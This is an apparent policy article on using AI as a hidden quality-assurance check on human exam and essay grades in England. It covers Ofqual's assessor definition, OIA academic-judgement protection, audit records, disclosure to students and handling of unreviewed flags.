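AI can't be the sole marker of regulated qualifications in England, partly because of how Ofqual's rules define an assessor. According to Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners' work*, an assessor has to be a person who marks work or reviews other people's marking, using criteria to judge what a learner has achieved, so an AI can't be one. The rule also applies when a school or college does the marking.

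Since the definition covers reviews as well as marking, an exam board couldn't let an AI alone confirm or reject an examiner's grade. A hidden check seems to stay within the rule because the AI only chooses which scripts a person should review. Williamson describes quality assurance as a promising use of AI and says Ofqual is "particularly supportive" of work to explore it. She would expect less evidence for a check than for a system that awards the grades, but she considers it an open question how much human involvement accountability requires. Ofqual (2024) last updated its AI policy in July 2026, so boards should work from that version.

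Ofqual's head, Sir Ian Bauckham, told MPs that students taking important exams should be able to ask why they got a particular mark, according to Sky News' *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat* (2026). He also warned that appeals would be "complex and difficult" if an AI had been the primary marker. With a hidden check, at least one examiner can always explain the mark without having to explain the AI.

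### Academic judgement in universities

Ofqual doesn't regulate university degrees. Students in England and Wales who have exhausted their university's procedures can complain to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA). But by law, the OIA can't consider a complaint to the extent that it concerns academic judgement, so it can't decide that an essay deserved a 14 when a lecturer gave it an 8.

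Wonkhe's Jim Dickinson argues that universities could lose the protection given to academic judgement if they let AI grade. The OIA's definition of academic judgement covers matters on which "the opinion of an academic expert is essential", and Dickinson reads this as protecting a view that an expert has actually formed. The OIA can examine whether anyone formed such a view, because that is a question of fact, and whether the university followed a fair process.

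Dickinson gives the example of an MBA student who told the OIA that AI had written the feedback on their dissertation. The university denied it, and the OIA found it reasonable to trust the marker's account over the output of an AI detection tool. He suggests that this defence would change once AI became an official part of marking, because the marker could no longer say that no AI was involved.

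His argument has little force against a hidden check when the first grade isn't flagged, because an academic read the essay and chose the grade without the AI. A reviewer who reads a flagged essay and disagrees with the AI has also exercised academic judgement. The protection looks doubtful only if the reviewer adopts the AI grade without forming a view, and the evidence that people defer to AI grades suggests that some reviewers would.

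But a hidden check also gives students new things to complain about. The OIA could ask whether the software received every page, whether the threshold was the same for everyone, or whether a flagged essay reached a reviewer. It could answer these questions without deciding what grade the essay deserved. A university that introduces a check to protect students should accept being judged on whether the check worked.

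It also isn't obvious that students should want universities to keep the protection in every case. If no academic has judged an essay, there seems little reason to stop an outside body from looking into the grade. Without the protection, the university would probably have to get an academic to mark the essay properly, since the OIA still wouldn't have the expertise to choose a grade itself.

### What to record

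A university can show that people made the decisions only if it recorded them at the time:

| Record | What it can establish |
|---|---|
| The first grade, and when the grader locked it | A person finished grading before the comparison |
| The AI grade, the model version, the instructions and the pages it received | What the AI assessed, and how |
| The threshold, and any changes to it | Whether every student got the same protection |
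| The reviewer's blind grade, and when they saw the other grades | Whether the reviewer formed an independent view |
| The final grade and a short reason for it | Why the grade changed or stayed the same |

The university can't reconstruct the AI's part in a grade later by running the essay through it again. Williamson notes that generative AI may produce different results for the same answer, and the supplier may have replaced the model by the time a student complains. The AI's explanation is worth keeping, but it may not accurately describe how the AI arrived at its grade.

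The industry association eAA, in its response to Ofqual's AI update, praises a marking system whose audit trails let people scrutinise every decision. If a log shows that a reviewer had an essay open for only four seconds, that is good evidence that the reviewer didn't read it, but even ten minutes wouldn't prove that the reviewer thought independently. This is why the blind grade is so useful.

Under the AI Act, users of high-risk systems will generally have to keep the logs they control for at least six months. That could be too short, because the OIA has normally given students 12 months after their university's final decision to bring a complaint. Under privacy law, however, an institution shouldn't keep personal data for longer than it needs. Deleting the AI grades of unflagged work immediately would reduce the data held, but nobody could then check whether a grade should have triggered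 a flag. Keeping them until the deadline for complaints has passed and then deleting them seems a reasonable compromise.

### What to tell students

Before they submit work, students should know that an AI will read it and that the AI's grade can't automatically become theirs. They also need to know who reviews flagged work, whether a review can lower a grade, and where the university sends their essays. One page could cover this. Calling the system "quality assurance" without mentioning AI would leave out the fact that many students care about most.

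Deciding what to tell students whose work was flagged is harder. A student whose essay dropped from 12 to 8 could fairly want to know that two people disagreed about it, but some universities might see no need to mention a change made before results came out, because the student never saw the first grade. When the reviewer keeps the original grade, which could be the usual outcome if most flags are false alarms, telling the student might encourage a hopeless appeal.

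Students could find out anyway by asking for their data, so secrecy would mainly favour those who know how to ask. A line on the results page, such as "a second examiner reviewed this work and confirmed the grade", would be accurate without suggesting that something had gone wrong. The university could give the AI grade and the reviewer's reason to anyone who asked.

### When nobody acts on a flag

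Suppose the AI gave the history essay 15 and the software flagged the first grader's 8, but the flag was still in a queue when the university published its results. The student later obtains the AI grade and appeals.

The student can argue that the university promised to review flagged work and didn't review this essay. That is a failure of procedure, which academic judgement doesn't excuse. It is a much better argument than "The AI gave me 15", because the AI may have overrated a fluent essay that missed the question. The natural remedy is to hold the missing review, with a reviewer who has seen neither grade. The grade should go up if the reviewer finds the loose sheet, and the 8 should stand if they find the essay off topic. The university should also look for other flagged essays that nobody reviewed, since those students have the same claim even if they never make it.

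If a reviewer considered the flag and rejected it, the student has much less to appeal against. The university can produce the blind grade and the reason for keeping the 8, and a further complaint would mostly be about academic judgement. For school exams in England, a large gap between the AI's grade and the examiner's wouldn't meet the legal test for changing a mark. The exam board would have to look at the script and find that the examiner's mark could not reasonably have been awarded.

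An exam office that reviews every flag can still reduce their number by raising the threshold. If the queue grows too long on Wednesday, the office might raise the threshold from 4 points to 8, so a 7-point gap that would have brought a review on Tuesday no longer does on Thursday. Students in the same exam then receive different protection depending on when their work was graded. To avoid this, the office could hold all flags until grading ends and review the largest gaps first, or decide in advance to delay the results if reviewers can't finish in time.
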